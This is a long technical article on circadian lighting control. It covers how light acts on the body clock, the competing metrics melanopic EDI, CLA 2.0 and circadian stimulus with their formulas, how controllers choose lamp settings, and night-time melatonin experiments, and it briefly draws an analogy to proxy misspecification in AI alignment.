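# Optimizing for human wellbeing when the science of the target is contested: the case of circadian lighting control

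## How light acts on the body clock, and what a lighting controller decides

Circadian lighting is indoor lighting that varies in brightness and color through the day to support people's sleep, alertness and health as well as help them see. Manufacturers also sell it as human-centric or integrative lighting. Lighting designers long focused almost only on vision, providing enough light on the desk and avoiding glare. That began to change early this century, when biologists discovered a light-sensing cell in the eye that sends signals to the body's internal clock. LED lamps then made it practical to adjust both the brightness and the spectrum (the mix of wavelengths) of a room's light. Houser and Esposito (2021), in *Human-Centric Lighting*, note that many American adults spend about 90% of their time in buildings, where days are dimmer and nights brighter than in nature. They also warn that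 "human-centric lighting" is, at its worst, a marketing phrase.

At eight on a weekday morning, the software that controls an office's ceiling lamps has to pick a brightness and a spectrum for the next hour. It can make the room bright and bluish, make it bright and neutral, or leave it at the level that reading and typing require. Specialists would disagree about which to choose. One would want strong, blue-rich light to shift everyone's body clock earlier. Another would agree about the brightness but calculate the value of the blue light with a different formula, and so choose different lamp settings. A third might doubt that an hour of office light does much for a rested person who has just walked to work in the sun. The software cannot avoid choosing, because the lamps will be at some setting during that hour even if it leaves them alone.

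### From the eye to the clock

The retina, at the back of the eye, contains rods, which detect rough shapes in dim light, and cones, which detect color, motion and fine detail in brighter light. It also contains intrinsically photosensitive retinal ganglion cells (ipRGCs), which biologists discovered more recently. These cells have a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, that responds most strongly to blue-cyan light with a wavelength of about 480 nanometers. According to *Human-Centric Lighting Research and Policy in the Melanopsin Age*, rods and cones signal contrast and discard the overall level of illumination, while ipRGCs signal the level itself. The melanopsin response also starts more slowly and lasts longer than that of rods and cones. These properties make ipRGCs well suited to setting the body clock, which depends on the general brightness of the surroundings rather than on visual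 detail.

Light signals reach the body's master clock through the retinohypothalamic tract, a nerve route separate from the one that carries signals for sight through the thalamus to the visual cortex. The clock is the suprachiasmatic nuclei, two small clusters of neurons deep in the brain. The intrinsically photosensitive retinal ganglion cells (ipRGCs) respond to light themselves, but *Lack of strong evidence for cone photoreceptors' contribution to human melatonin suppression* describes human wiring in which they also receive input from rods and longer-wavelength cones, and short-wavelength cones inhibit them. The dispute over how to measure light is partly about how much these extra inputs matter in an ordinary room.

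The body clock's own cycle lasts about 24.2 hours on average (Schlangen and Price, 2021, *The Lighting Environment, Its Metrology, and Non-visual Responses*), so it drifts without a daily cycle of light and dark. A person living in constant dim light would go to bed a little later every day. Light corrects this drift daily, a process called entrainment.

The clock also controls melatonin, a hormone that the pineal gland releases at night. In someone with regular habits, melatonin starts to rise about two hours before bedtime and falls away around waking. Researchers use it to measure two things that are easy to confuse. The time when it starts to rise in dim light shows circadian phase, the time on the person's body clock. The amount it drops when someone switches on a lamp at night, called melatonin suppression, shows how strongly that light acts at that moment.

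### Why the hour matters

Light can shift the body clock earlier (a phase advance) or later (a phase delay), and the body's rhythms, including sleepiness, shift with it. Light in the evening and the first part of the night delays the clock, and light late in the night or early in the morning advances it. The effect changes from delay to advance near the time when body temperature is lowest, typically about two hours before a person usually wakes. Chronobiologists plot the size and direction of the shift against the time of exposure in a phase response curve.

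The reversal keeps the clock in step with the sun by reducing errors in either direction. If a person's clock is running late, dawn arrives during the body's late night, when light pushes the clock earlier. If the clock is running early, the body's night begins before dusk, and the remaining daylight pushes the clock later.

The same indoor lamp setting can advance one person's body clock and delay another's. For an office worker who usually wakes at seven, the switch from delay to advance comes by about five, so bright light at eight advances her clock. Her colleague flew in yesterday from a city four hours behind, so his switch will not come until about nine, local time. Light at eight delays his clock, moving it further from the schedule he has to keep. The problem also occurs without travel, but is harder to see. López-Velasco, Reichert and Cajochen (2026), in *Can Morning Light Phase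 Advance Human Melatonin Rhythms*, note that light at a fixed hour falls at a different point on each person's response curve and may occasionally shift people's clocks in opposite directions.

Most office hours fall in the biological day, the middle of the curve. Bessman, Harrison and colleagues (2026) write in *Considerations and guidelines for photic measurement in field studies* that light shifts the clock little or not at all during this period. Stewart and Albrecht (2025) write in *Beyond vision* that the human curve, unlike that of the mouse, has no "dead zone", a stretch of hours in which light has no effect. Whether the daytime effect is small or absent determines whether a controller has any reason to consider clock phase at noon.

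*The Acute Effects of Intermittent Light Exposure in the Evening on Alertness* distinguishes two ways that light affects alertness. Light shifts the body clock, which changes when people feel sleepy, and it also acts directly as a stimulant. The direct effect can appear within minutes. Where bright light has this effect, it makes people more alert both day and night, whereas its effect on the clock reverses with the time of day. The two effects mostly work in the same direction at eight in the morning, but they conflict at ten in the evening, because the light that keeps someone working also delays their sleep.

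### The parts of a controller

An ordinary automatic lighting system has little to do with the body clock. In the office system of *ISLS* (2025), each ceiling fixture combines an LED, a driver that regulates it, an infrared sensor that detects people, a light sensor and a controller module. The system works in a closed loop, with the controller using the sensor readings to correct the lamps. It is designed to save energy while keeping the room adequately lit, and instruments can measure both.

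A ceiling sensor cannot measure an occupant's body clock, so a circadian controller needs a model, a set of equations that predicts the clock's state from the light the person has received. *Personalized Office Lighting for Circadian Health and Improved Sleep* (Papatsimpa and Linnartz, 2020) describes a controller that uses such a model to pick a dimming level for each office hour. One part of the model treats the clock as an oscillator that light speeds up or slows down, and another tracks the pressure to sleep that builds during waking hours. Together they predict when the worker would wake without an alarm. The controller then searches for the lighting schedule that brings that waking time closest to the time the job requires, while taking into account energy use and the brightness the worker prefers.

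That design already involves a scientific judgment, because the model's light input is in lux, the standard unit of illuminance, which weights light by the eye's sensitivity in daytime vision. The model would treat two lamps with equal lux as the same even if they emitted very different amounts of blue light.

The controller's inputs are uncertain too. The body clock responds to light that reaches the eye, and Bessman and colleagues note that how much of a lamp's light reaches the retina depends partly on where people look, whether they squint, the shape of the brow and the yellowing of the lens with age. Wearable sensors could reduce this uncertainty. *Light Exposure as a Modifiable Determinant of Mental Health* describes possible systems that would continuously track light exposure, sleep or circadian phase and tailor their advice to each person, though the clinical evidence for them is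 still emerging.

### Target, proxy and objective

The target of a circadian controller is the wellbeing of the people in the room. No instrument measures wellbeing, so designers use a proxy that they can measure or at least calculate. The objective is the quantity the controller is instructed to maximize or keep within limits. Papatsimpa and Linnartz use the gap between natural and required waking times as the proxy, and the objective is to make that gap small within the limits of energy and preference.

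Research on AI alignment studies the same problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe an autonomous system as a specified goal and an algorithm that computes the best behavior for it. They illustrate what can go wrong with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his wish didn't account for food. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a more exact test, by which a proxy is misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the true goal. For a lighting controller, the damaging error is at the top of the ranking, where the setting that scores best is not the best one for the occupants.

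A proxy can also mislead when designers mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and an assistant that cannot tell the difference will serve her badly. An earlier rise in melatonin is likewise a means, wanted only for its effects. It helps a person who lies awake until 2 a.m. and has to be up at 6, but it is a nuisance to one who already falls asleep early in the evening.

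A lighting designer may write down everything she knows and still have the wrong objective, because scientists disagree about how lamp settings affect wellbeing. Midas's problem was different, since he knew he wanted to eat and only failed to include it in his wish.

### Four disagreements

Specialists who argue about the eight o'clock setting may be addressing different questions. It helps to separate these questions because the evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to another.

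Researchers disagree partly about the metric, the formula that turns a light's spectrum and intensity into one number. In *Recommendations for daytime, evening, and nighttime indoor light exposure*, Brown, Brainard and colleagues (2022) reject ordinary lux for this purpose because it gives too much weight to wavelengths that melanopsin barely responds to. The main competing metrics are melanopic equivalent daylight illuminance (melanopic EDI), which measures stimulation of melanopsin, and circadian stimulus (CS), which predicts melatonin suppression. Experiments can compare them using lights that score alike on one metric and differently on the other.

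Agreement on a metric would not settle how much light people need, or when. Brown and colleagues propose numerical thresholds for day, evening and night. Piper, Broszio and colleagues (2026), in *Bright days, dark nights*, endorse the same broad pattern but want to give the public a general direction rather than a universal dose, because people and their circumstances vary so much. Whether daytime light affects people's response to evening light is also contested. Schlangen and Price write that daytime light reduces sensitivity to light late in the evening. When Spitschan, Kervezee and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based public health messaging on the non-visual effects of ocular light exposure*, put a similar statement to a panel of specialists, it fell short of consensus, and the organizers dropped it for lack of evidence. An office controller that provides brighter daytime light for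 this reason could protect people who go home to bright screens, or it could waste electricity. Studies that vary the dose and follow people from the office into the night can provide evidence on this.

Another choice is which biological outcome to use. Melatonin suppression is much easier to measure than a shift of the body clock, and researchers have often used it as a proxy for that shift. Blume, Garbazza and Spitschan (2019), in *Effects of light on human circadian rhythms, sleep and mood*, advise against this because the two responses appear to be separable. Houser and Esposito also question whether melatonin suppression is a good proxy for alertness. It seems an especially odd proxy in an office, where workers on a normal schedule have almost no melatonin to suppress for most of the day. Research that measures several outcomes in the same people under the same light would help.

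Even if a controller could shift someone's body clock by a known amount, it would still be unclear how the shift would affect their life. Standard tests of alertness use simple tasks, such as sustaining attention, and Houser and Esposito doubt that the scores carry over to real work. What happens after people leave the building can also counteract the effects of office lighting. Field trials and occupants' own accounts are the relevant evidence, but they cannot fully settle the question, because how much sleep tonight is worth giving up to be more alert now depends partly on what the person wants.

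These disagreements are separate but linked, because a threshold is expressed in the units of a particular metric and based on measurements of a particular biological response. A designer who changes the metric or the response cannot assume the old threshold still applies.

### Why complaints may not reveal an error

Building operators have long relied on complaints to find out that a control system is wrong. Goins and Moezzi (2012), in *Links between occupant complaint handling and building performance*, call dealing with complaints basic to operators' everyday work. Ruiz, Day and colleagues, in *Communication Breakdown*, describe the channels for feedback, which include surveys, work orders and apps, and note that most of it is negative and unsolicited. Relying on complaints makes sense for temperature, because a cold person knows that she is cold, knows roughly why, and can tell when the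 problem has gone away.

She has much less evidence when the light shifts her body clock. The shift shows up hours later, at home, as trouble falling asleep or getting up, which coffee, stress or a late film could explain just as well. She may not notice the cause even while it is happening, since some changes of spectrum don't change how the light looks. And if the lighting merely fails to deliver a benefit, she won't feel that anything is wrong.

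Responding to complaints can even move the system away from its target. Suppose that strong morning light would help most of the staff, but several people find it harsh and object. The operator dims the lamps, and the objections stop. Comfort has improved, but the light now has less effect on the body clock, and no one has reported that loss. Goins and Moezzi give a more general reason to distrust a lack of complaints: operators who are sensitive to complaints may manage the complaints themselves, which can reduce their number without improving the building's performance, and may even make it worse. Surveys only partly fill the gap, because the answers depend on the questions. A questionnaire about glare and brightness would not reveal that someone's body clock was running forty minutes late.

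## The rival metrics of circadian light and how each is calculated

Every metric in this dispute starts from the same measurement. A technician holds a spectroradiometer where an occupant's eye would be and records how much power arrives at each wavelength, from violet at about 380 nanometers to deep red at about 780. Each metric then converts those readings into a single number.

Calculating lux, melanopic EDI or circadian light involves multiplying the light's power at each wavelength by a sensitivity between zero and one, then summing the products. The three metrics differ in their sensitivity curves, and circadian light also requires a good deal of further arithmetic on the sums.

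### Lux and color temperature

Illuminance uses V(λ), a curve for the eye's sensitivity in daytime vision that peaks in the green at 555 nanometers:

illuminance (lx) = 683 × ∫ E(λ) V(λ) dλ

Here E(λ) is the power reaching each square meter at wavelength λ, the integral adds up the products across the spectrum, and 683 is a constant in lumens per watt. At 480 nanometers, close to melanopsin's peak, V(λ) is about 0.14. A watt of this blue-cyan light therefore adds about a seventh as much to a lux reading as a watt of green light at 555 nanometers, although it stimulates melanopsin far more.

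Schlangen and Price measured how large the resulting error can be, using a mobile phone at full brightness 15 centimeters from the eye. A green screen and a lilac screen both produced 7.8 lx, but the melanopic EDI was 8.6 lx for green and 34.0 lx for lilac.

Correlated color temperature (CCT) is the temperature of the glowing black body whose color looks most like the lamp's. It describes how the light looks, and light with many different spectra can look the same. When the US Department of Energy (2017) grouped 457 LED samples by nominal CCT, products in the same group often differed in spectral content. LEDs Magazine's *Industry must move beyond CCT to articulate circadian metrics* compares two LEDs with identical CCT, one of which must deliver significantly more light to the eye to reach the same circadian stimulus.

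Ranking lamps by CCT can even put them in the wrong order. The Lighting Research Center, where the circadian stimulus model originated, publishes a look-up table for a typical office. With 300 lx on the desk, a 3,500 K fluorescent tube gives a circadian stimulus of 0.24 at the eye, while an older type of tube at 4,000 K, which looks bluer, gives only 0.13.

CCT works reasonably well within one family of lamps. Schlangen and Price examined 25 household LED bulbs, all of which combined a blue LED with a yellow phosphor, and found that CCT explained 87% of the variation in melanopic content per lux. It fails for comparisons between different types of light source. At 6,500 K, the LEDs in their sample had about 25% less melanopic content per lux than daylight at the same color temperature, and the shortfall was larger at other color temperatures. CCT also doesn't measure the amount of light,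 so a setting of 6,500 K could describe a bright room or a nearly dark one.

### Melanopic EDI and equivalent melanopic lux

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which writes international standards for measuring light, published CIE S 026 in 2018. The standard contains a sensitivity curve for each of the five kinds of light-sensing cell in the retina: the three types of cone, the rods and the ipRGCs. The ipRGC curve, s_mel(λ), describes melanopsin's sensitivity to light that has passed through a human lens. It peaks at about 490 nanometers, slightly above the pigment's own peak, because the lens absorbs some of the shorter wavelengths.

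The calculation has two steps. The first is the familiar weighting:

melanopic irradiance = ∫ E(λ) s_mel(λ) dλ

This gives a result in watts per square meter, which few lighting designers work with. The second step converts it to lux by comparison with D65, a standard daylight spectrum with a CCT of about 6,500 K. Each lumen of D65 carries 1.3262 milliwatts of melanopic power, according to Zeng, Soreze and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative Lighting Aimed at Patients with Psychiatric and Neurological Disorders*. So:

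melanopic EDI (lx) = melanopic irradiance (mW/m²) ÷ 1.3262

The phone's white screen gave a melanopic irradiance of about 85 milliwatts per square meter. Dividing by 1.3262 gives about 64 lx, which means the screen stimulates melanopsin as much as 64 lx of standard daylight would. The screen's ordinary illuminance was 73 lx.

An accurateultimate result depends on the light source's actual spectrum. Schlangen and Price repeated the phone calculation assuming the screen resembled a standard white LED, and got 46 lx, almost 30% too low. A controller that uses a generic lamp spectrum could produce the same kind of error. The result also depends on where the light is measured. Recommendations described by the CIE (2023) use melanopic EDI at eye height in the direction of view, whereas conventional lighting codes mostly specify light falling on the desk.

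The melanopic daylight efficacy ratio (melanopic DER) is melanopic EDI divided by ordinary illuminance. Designers also call it the M/P ratio, for melanopic to photopic. It is 1 for D65 by definition and about 0.88 for the phone's white screen. The ratio is convenient because it depends only on the lamp's spectrum, so multiplying it by the lux at the eye gives the melanopic EDI.

The ratio of melanopic EDI to photopic illuminance is a poor guide to light's effect on its own, because it does not measure the amount of light. Daylight at 10 lx has a ratio of 1 and a melanopic EDI of 10 lx, while a warm lamp with a ratio of 0.4 has a melanopic EDI of 40 lx at 100 lx. Zeng and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that light with a ratio above 0.8 is stimulating and light with a ratio below 0.3 promotes sleep. In the hospital room they monitored, the ratio stayed between 0.45 and 0.6 through the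 evening and night while the melanopic EDI was low, and they concluded that the ratio was ambiguous in dim light.

Many specifications still use an older unit, equivalent melanopic lux (EML), which is in the WELL Building Standard, a private certification scheme. Lowry (2018), in *A comparison of metrics proposed for circadian lighting*, explains that its scale makes EML equal to ordinary lux for a spectrum with the same power at every wavelength. Melanopic EDI equals ordinary lux for standard daylight instead. The melanopsin curve is the same in both, so the two differ only by a constant:

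EML = 1.104 × melanopic EDI

A requirement of 200 EML is equivalent to about 181 lx melanopic EDI. There is no scientific disagreement between the two metrics, but a programmer who confuses their units will be off by about 10%.

Both units are additive. If one lamp contributes 60 lx of melanopic EDI at the eye and a window contributes 90 lx, the total is 150 lx, so a controller can store one number for each lamp and add them up. Additivity is also a biological assumption, since it means that light of one wavelength never interferes with the effect of another. CIE S 026 provides five separate measurements so that researchers can test how much each type of cell contributes to driving the body clock, without assuming that melanopsin alone does so. Treating the melanopic measurement as sufficient for design is a further assumption, which the metric's supporters defend as a good approximation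 for most practical lighting.

### Circadian light and the blue-yellow switch

Mark Rea, Mariana Figueiro and their colleagues reject that approximation. Their model represents a circuit in the retina in which rods and cones modify the melanopsin signal before it reaches the brain. They first published it in 2005 and revised it in *Modeling Circadian Phototransduction* (Rea, Nagare and Figueiro, 2021). The spectral part of the model outputs circadian light (CLA), called CLA 2.0 in the revised version.

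The formula looks forbidding in print, but it uses only four weighted sums of the spectrum:

- M, the power weighted by melanopsin's sensitivity
- S, the power weighted by the sensitivity of the short-wavelength (blue) cones
- V, the power weighted by V(λ), which stands for the other two types of cone
- R, the power weighted by the sensitivity of the rods

S and V include a correction for the macular pigment, a yellow filter over the center of the retina. From these sums the model first works out whether the light is bluish or yellowish:

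b − y = S − 0.2616 × V

Then it calculates how strongly the rods hold back the response. Two versions of this rod term appear in the formula:

B₁ = R ÷ (V + S) × (1 − e^(−R/6.5))

B₂ = R ÷ (V + 0.16 × S) × (1 − e^(−R/6.5))

Finally, it chooses one of two equations. For yellowish light, with b − y at or below zero:

CLA 2.0 = 1548 × [M − 2.30 × B₁]

For bluish light, with b − y above zero:

CLA 2.0 = 1548 × [M − 2.30 × B₁ + 0.21 × (b − y) − 1.60 × B₂]

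The M term is melanopsin's direct response, much as in melanopic EDI but with a slightly different curve that peaks at 485 nanometers. The B₁ term lowers that response because, in the proposed circuit, rod signals raise the amount of light that ipRGCs need before they respond. The fraction at the front of B₁ compares rod activity with cone activity, so active cones weaken the rods' effect. The exponential part describes how the rod signal grows with the light and then levels off.

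The remaining terms apply only to bluish light, where a pathway from the blue cones adds to the melanopsin signal in proportion to b − y. B₂ is a rod threshold on that pathway. For real white lamps, these terms apply above a CCT of about 3,710 K, according to Khanh, Vinh and Bodrogi (2023), in *Numerical correlation between non-visual metrics and brightness metrics*. This CCT is between the "warm white" of a living room and the "neutral white" of most offices.

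Rea and colleagues included the blue-yellow pathway because of experiments in which two colors of light together suppressed less melatonin than their separate effects would predict, which they call subadditivity. Adding yellow light to a bluish room shrinks the b − y term, and enough yellow light removes it. Melanopic EDI cannot reproduce this with any choice of constants, because a weighted sum has no interaction terms. This is the main scientific difference between the metrics, and the night-time experiments in the next section are relevant to it.

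The switch makes the calculated CLA drop suddenly at the boundary. When a white light becomes slightly bluer and b − y rises just above zero, the added blue term is still almost nothing, but the second rod term is subtracted at full size. The drop was much larger in the earlier formula, which used melanopsin alone for yellowish light and subtracted a single large rod term for bluish light. Khanh and colleagues consider the problem solved in CLA 2.0. The printed equations still contain a step, but for ordinary white light it is less than half its former size.

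The CLA of a mixture is not the sum of the CLAs of its parts, so control software that blends a warm and a cool LED channel has to recompute CLA from the combined spectrum at each setting. An optimizer set to raise CLA at constant lux might also settle just on the yellow side of the switch, where CLA is higher, perhaps more because of the equations than because of how the retina responds.

### From circadian light to circadian stimulus

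CLA measures the effective amount of light, and the second half of the model converts that amount into a response, the circadian stimulus:

CS = 0.7 × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (CLA ÷ 355.7)^1.1026)]

CS can approach but never exceed 0.7. At a CLA of 355.7, CS is half that maximum, or 0.35. The exponent, 1.1026, sets how steeply the curve rises. For an hour of light early in the night, CS is the predicted share of melatonin suppressed, so a CS of 0.30 corresponds to a predicted suppression of 30%.

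The curve relating CS to CLA is steep in dim light and flat in bright light. A CLA of 137 gives a CS of 0.18, and doubling it to 274 gives 0.30. A CLA of 1,000 gives 0.53, and doubling that to 2,000 gives only 0.61. When a bright light doubles in intensity, its melanopic EDI also doubles. A controller programmed to balance CS against electricity costs will therefore stop brightening the room fairly soon, whereas one programmed only to maximize melanopic EDI will keep going until the lamps reach their limit. The comparison is slightly unfair to melanopic EDI, which was meant to measure a stimulus rather than a response, so its proper counterpart is CLA. But software maximizes whatever number its designer supplies, and designers can easily lose this distinction when they apply published research to lighting controls.

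Rea and colleagues later added two multipliers, so that CLA × t × f replaces CLA in the formula. Here t is the duration of exposure in hours, which they tested between half an hour and three hours, and f represents how much of the visual field the light fills. The value of f is 2 for light from all directions, 1 for a light box on a desk and 0.5 for ceiling downlights. A CLA of 274 from a light box gives a CS of 0.30 after an hour. The same CLA from downlights gives 0.18 after an hour and 0.30 after two. This adjustment is substantial for a controller of ceiling lamps, but Khanh and colleagues found the three categories too imprecise for practical lighting and set f to 1 in all their calculations.

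Researchers disagree about what CS measures. In an exchange in a lighting journal, Schlangen, Belgers and colleagues (2022), in *Further discussion in response to MS Rea, The law of reciprocity holds*, objected that the model cannot account for melatonin suppression above 70%, does not distinguish natural pupils from drug-dilated ones, and does not comply with the International System of Units (SI). Rea replied that they had misunderstood the model. He said that CS describes the signal the retina sends to the clock, day or night, and that melatonin suppression was merely a convenient way to infer it. He compared CS with V(λ), which researchers derived largely from experiments with flickering lights but never intended as a measure of sensitivity to flicker. On SI compliance, he argued that standardized light units serve commerce and have no particular value for studying the retina scientifically.

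The comparison with V(λ) reasonably describes how scientists build metrics. But if CS is a retinal signal, a value of 0.30 in an office at noon no longer means 30% of anything a researcher can measure in the worker's saliva, and the evidence for using that level by day has to come from daytime studies.

### Predicting melatonin suppression from melanopic EDI

Supporters of melanopic EDI needed a response curve of their own. Giménez and colleagues produced one in 2022 from 29 published studies of melatonin suppression at night. They used a machine-learning method to find which variables predicted the results best, and then fitted a curve to those variables. Zeng and colleagues print the formula, which in slightly rearranged form is:

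suppression (%) = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + [log₁₀(melanopic EDI × 10⁶) ÷ D]^7.496)

D = 9.002 − 0.008 × minutes of exposure − 0.462 × pupil state

Pupil state is 1 if researchers dilated the pupils with drugs and 0 if not. The factor of a million keeps the logarithm positive in very dim light. Suppression has a ceiling of 100% and is 50% when the logarithm equals D. Longer exposure lowers D, so less light is needed to reach 50%.

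With undilated pupils and an hour's exposure, D is 8.522, and the formula gives 47% suppression at a melanopic EDI of 250 lx and 54% at 500 lx. Like CS, this curve flattens as the light gets brighter. Dilating the pupils reduces the light needed for 50% suppression by a factor of about 2.9. In a real room, pupils widen and narrow freely, and Zeng and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how the formula should handle this. They suggest the undilated version as a rule of thumb.

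Khanh and colleagues compared the two response curves across 884 measured spectra, for an hour's exposure. The curves ranked the lights almost identically (r² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship) but predicted different amounts of suppression. For a light with a CS of 0.30, which means 30% suppression, the Giménez formula predicted about 45%. A designer who copies "30% suppression" from a CS specification into software that uses the Giménez formula will therefore make the room much dimmer than specified.

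The models also weigh duration against brightness differently. In the extended CS formula, three hours of light have the same effect as one hour at three times the CLA. In the Giménez formula, the melanopic EDI needed for 50% suppression falls from about 330 lx for one hour to about 36 lx for three, a ninefold reduction. The difference matters most for long, dim exposures, such as a typical evening at home.

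Both curves come from experiments at night, but people also apply them to daytime light. Zeng and colleagues entered a 12-hour day at 250 lx, calculated 99.85% melatonin suppression, and took this as support for recommending 250 lx during the day, assuming that near-complete suppression goes with benefits to health and thinking. Their argument depends entirely on that assumption, since there is hardly any melatonin to suppress during the day.

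### The same lamps under both metrics

Whether the differences between metrics affect a purchase depends on the lamps. Lowry calculated several metrics for 16 typical white lamps, using the older CLA formula. The table below shows five of these lamps, with his EML values converted to melanopic EDI. The last two columns give the ordinary illuminance at the eye that each lamp would need to reach two daytime levels from rival recommendations, a melanopic EDI of 250 lx and a CS of 0.30. These illuminances are calculated from Lowry's ratios and rounded. The ratios treat CLA as proportional to lux, which is very nearly true at indoor light levels.

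| Lamp | Melanopic EDI per lux | CLA per lux (older formula) | Lux needed for melanopic EDI of 250 lx | Lux needed for CS of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent, 3,000 K | 0.44 | 0.89 | 560 | 310 |
| LED, 3,000 K | 0.38 | 0.77 | 660 | 360 |
| Fluorescent, 4,000 K | 0.51 | 0.98 | 490 | 280 |
| LED, 4,000 K | 0.62 | 0.66 | 410 | 420 |
| LED, 5,896 K | 0.68 | 1.12 | 370 | 240 |

Melanopic EDI and the older CLA lead to opposite choices between the 3,000 K and 4,000 K LEDs. For a strong morning signal, a designer using melanopic EDI will buy the 4,000 K lamp, which reaches the target with well over a third less light, while a designer using CLA will buy the 3,000 K lamp. In the evening, when both want a weak signal and enough light to read by, their choices reverse.

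The reversal occurs because the older CLA formula uses different equations for yellowish and bluish light. For yellowish light, it was a melanopsin measure on another scale, and it comes to about twice the melanopic EDI for the incandescent lamp, the 3,000 K LED and the 4,000 K fluorescent. The 4,000 K LED has the same color temperature as the fluorescent but counts as bluish, so the rod term lowers its CLA to slightly more than its melanopic EDI. Over all 16 lamps, the rank correlation between EML and the older CLA was only 0.40.

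CLA 2.0 removed much of this conflict. Across the spectra that Khanh and colleagues analyzed, which included daylight and fluorescent lamps as well as LEDs, the r² between CLA and melanopic EDI rose from 0.72 with the older formula to 0.97 with the new one. They offer a conversion for general use:

melanopic EDI ≈ 0.679 × CLA 2.0 − 8.3

Its typical error of about 21 lx is tolerable in a bright office but too large for it to be useful in a dim bedroom. Agreement is also weaker for warm lamps (r² = 0.81), so reversals between particular warm products remain possible. The revision changed CLA so much that the old and new versions agree poorly for warm light (r² = 0.41). A controller that still runs the older formula is using a model that its creators have replaced.

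With the current formulas, the two camps differ more in where they set the target than in how they weigh the spectrum. Schlangen, Belgers and colleagues computed both metrics for 1,495 white LEDs and found that a CS of 0.30 corresponded to less than 250 lx of melanopic EDI for every one. In an evening example from Rea's reply, an incandescent lamp reaches the melanopic camp's recommended limit, a melanopic EDI of 10 lx, at 20 lx of ordinary light at the eye. It reaches the rival limit, a CS of 0.10, at 80 lx. A controller set to the stricter limit would therefore leave the living room a quarter as bright as the other limit would. Replacing the CLA formula with the melanopic one would not close that gap, because the gap comes from the thresholds.

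### What neither metric includes

Melanopic EDI, CLA and CS are calculated without the time of day or the time on the occupant's body clock, so the same lamp has the same scores at noon and at midnight. An office worker and a jet-lagged colleague under the same light at eight in the morning get identical scores, even though the light can shift their clocks in opposite directions. A controller therefore needs another way to determine the direction of the shift, usually a separate model of the body clock.

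The calculation also leaves out earlier light, although Rea and colleagues acknowledge that daytime exposure changes how much melatonin the same lamp suppresses in the evening. They also acknowledge that their model cannot predict the effect of intermittent light, which people get when they walk between a desk, a corridor and a window. The spectral weighting may also change during a single exposure. In *The spectral sensitivity of human circadian phase resetting and melatonin suppression* (2022), the wavelength that suppressed melatonin most effectively moved from 441 to 485 nanometers over six and a half hours, a change that no single sensitivity curve can represent.

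People also differ in their sensitivity to light. Schlangen and Price cite evidence that the melanopic EDI needed to suppress half of a person's melatonin varies more than tenfold between people. At equal lux, the 4,000 K LED in the table delivers about 1.6 times the melanopic EDI of the 3,000 K LED, and two people under the same lamp can easily differ in sensitivity by more than that.

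## Night-time laboratory experiments on melatonin and the body clock

Melanopic EDI and circadian stimulus are both based on the same kind of experiment. A volunteer comes to a laboratory in the evening and sits in dim light, which lets melatonin rise undisturbed. At a set hour the researchers switch on a test light, and take blood or saliva samples before and after it. The volunteer repeats the routine on another night without the test light. Melatonin suppression is how much lower the volunteer's melatonin is on the night with the test light than on the night without it.

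Measuring a shift of the body clock takes longer than measuring melatonin suppression. Researchers must find when melatonin starts to rise in dim light, apply the test light, and find that time again, usually an evening later. *Power Analysis for Human Melatonin Suppression Experiments* points out that even the simpler suppression experiments have high staff and laboratory assay costs and demand a lot of patience from participants. This helps explain why many of them have only ten or twenty volunteers.

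### Two action spectra

To identify an unknown light-sensitive pigment, biologists measure how many photons of each wavelength it takes to produce the same effect. The result is called an action spectrum. Two laboratories published action spectra for melatonin suppression in 2001, before anyone knew which pigment was responsible.

Brainard, Hanifin and colleagues (2001), in *Action Spectrum for Melatonin Regulation in Humans*, tested 72 people aged 18 to 30. Each arrived at midnight, received eye drops that widened the pupils, and sat blindfolded until two in the morning. The researchers then drew blood, removed the blindfold and had the volunteer look into a white dome that filled the field of view with light of a single wavelength. They drew blood again at half past three. For each of eight wavelengths between 440 and 600 nanometers, eight volunteers returned about once a week to be tested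 at a different brightness. Another eight volunteers were tested at a single brightness at 420 nanometers. The study included 627 tests.

At each of the eight wavelengths, melatonin suppression rose with brightness along an S-shaped curve, and the same curve fitted all eight when shifted along the brightness axis. A single pigment would produce this pattern, because wavelength affects the chance that a pigment molecule absorbs a photon but not how the molecule responds once it has absorbed one. Sensitivity peaked at about 464 nanometers, in the blue, and matched that of neither the rods nor the cones.

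Thapan, Arendt and Skene (2001), in *An action spectrum for melatonin suppression*, ran 215 trials on 22 people. Their exposures lasted 30 minutes instead of 90, and they timed each one to the volunteer's own melatonin rhythm. The best-fitting pigment peaked at 459 nanometers after they corrected for the light that the lens absorbs, and at 468 without the correction.

The two results are close to each other but match melanopsin less well. The pigment's sensitivity peaks near 479 nanometers, according to *Human melanopsin forms a pigment maximally sensitive to blue light*, which is 20 nanometers above Thapan and colleagues' lens-corrected figure. Thapan and colleagues found that sensitivity did not fall at 424 nanometers, the shortest wavelength they tried, and suggested that the blue cones might be contributing. In a later experiment with 60-minute exposures, shown in *Light Modulation of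 Human Clocks, Wake, and Sleep*, suppression was strongest at 484 nanometers, a peak that melanopsin alone could nearly account for.

This gap of about 20 nanometers is one reason the two camps never agreed. When Rea and colleagues refitted their circadian light model to the 2001 data with the CIE's standard sensitivity curves, its predictions got worse, which they attributed to the melanopsin curve. They called this the first test, though an indirect one, of whether the CIE's melanopsin curve suits the human body clock. The two melanopsin curves peak only five nanometers apart, so the choice between them matters more for colored laboratory light than for an office lamp.

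### When adding light reduces the effect

An action spectrum tests one wavelength at a time, whereas a white lamp emits all of them together. If the eye added up their separate effects, the action spectrum would be enough to predict the response to any lamp. Experiments that Figueiro, Rea and their colleagues published between 2004 and 2008 suggest that it does not. They reported subadditivity, meaning that the combined response is smaller than the sum of the separate responses, which is why the CLA formula has a blue-yellow term. Rea, Nagare and Figueiro (2020), in *Predictions of melatonin suppression during the early biological night*, summarize the finding as showing that adding light reduced the response under some conditions. The Lighting Research Center (2019) argues that any definition of circadian light has to include such interactions.

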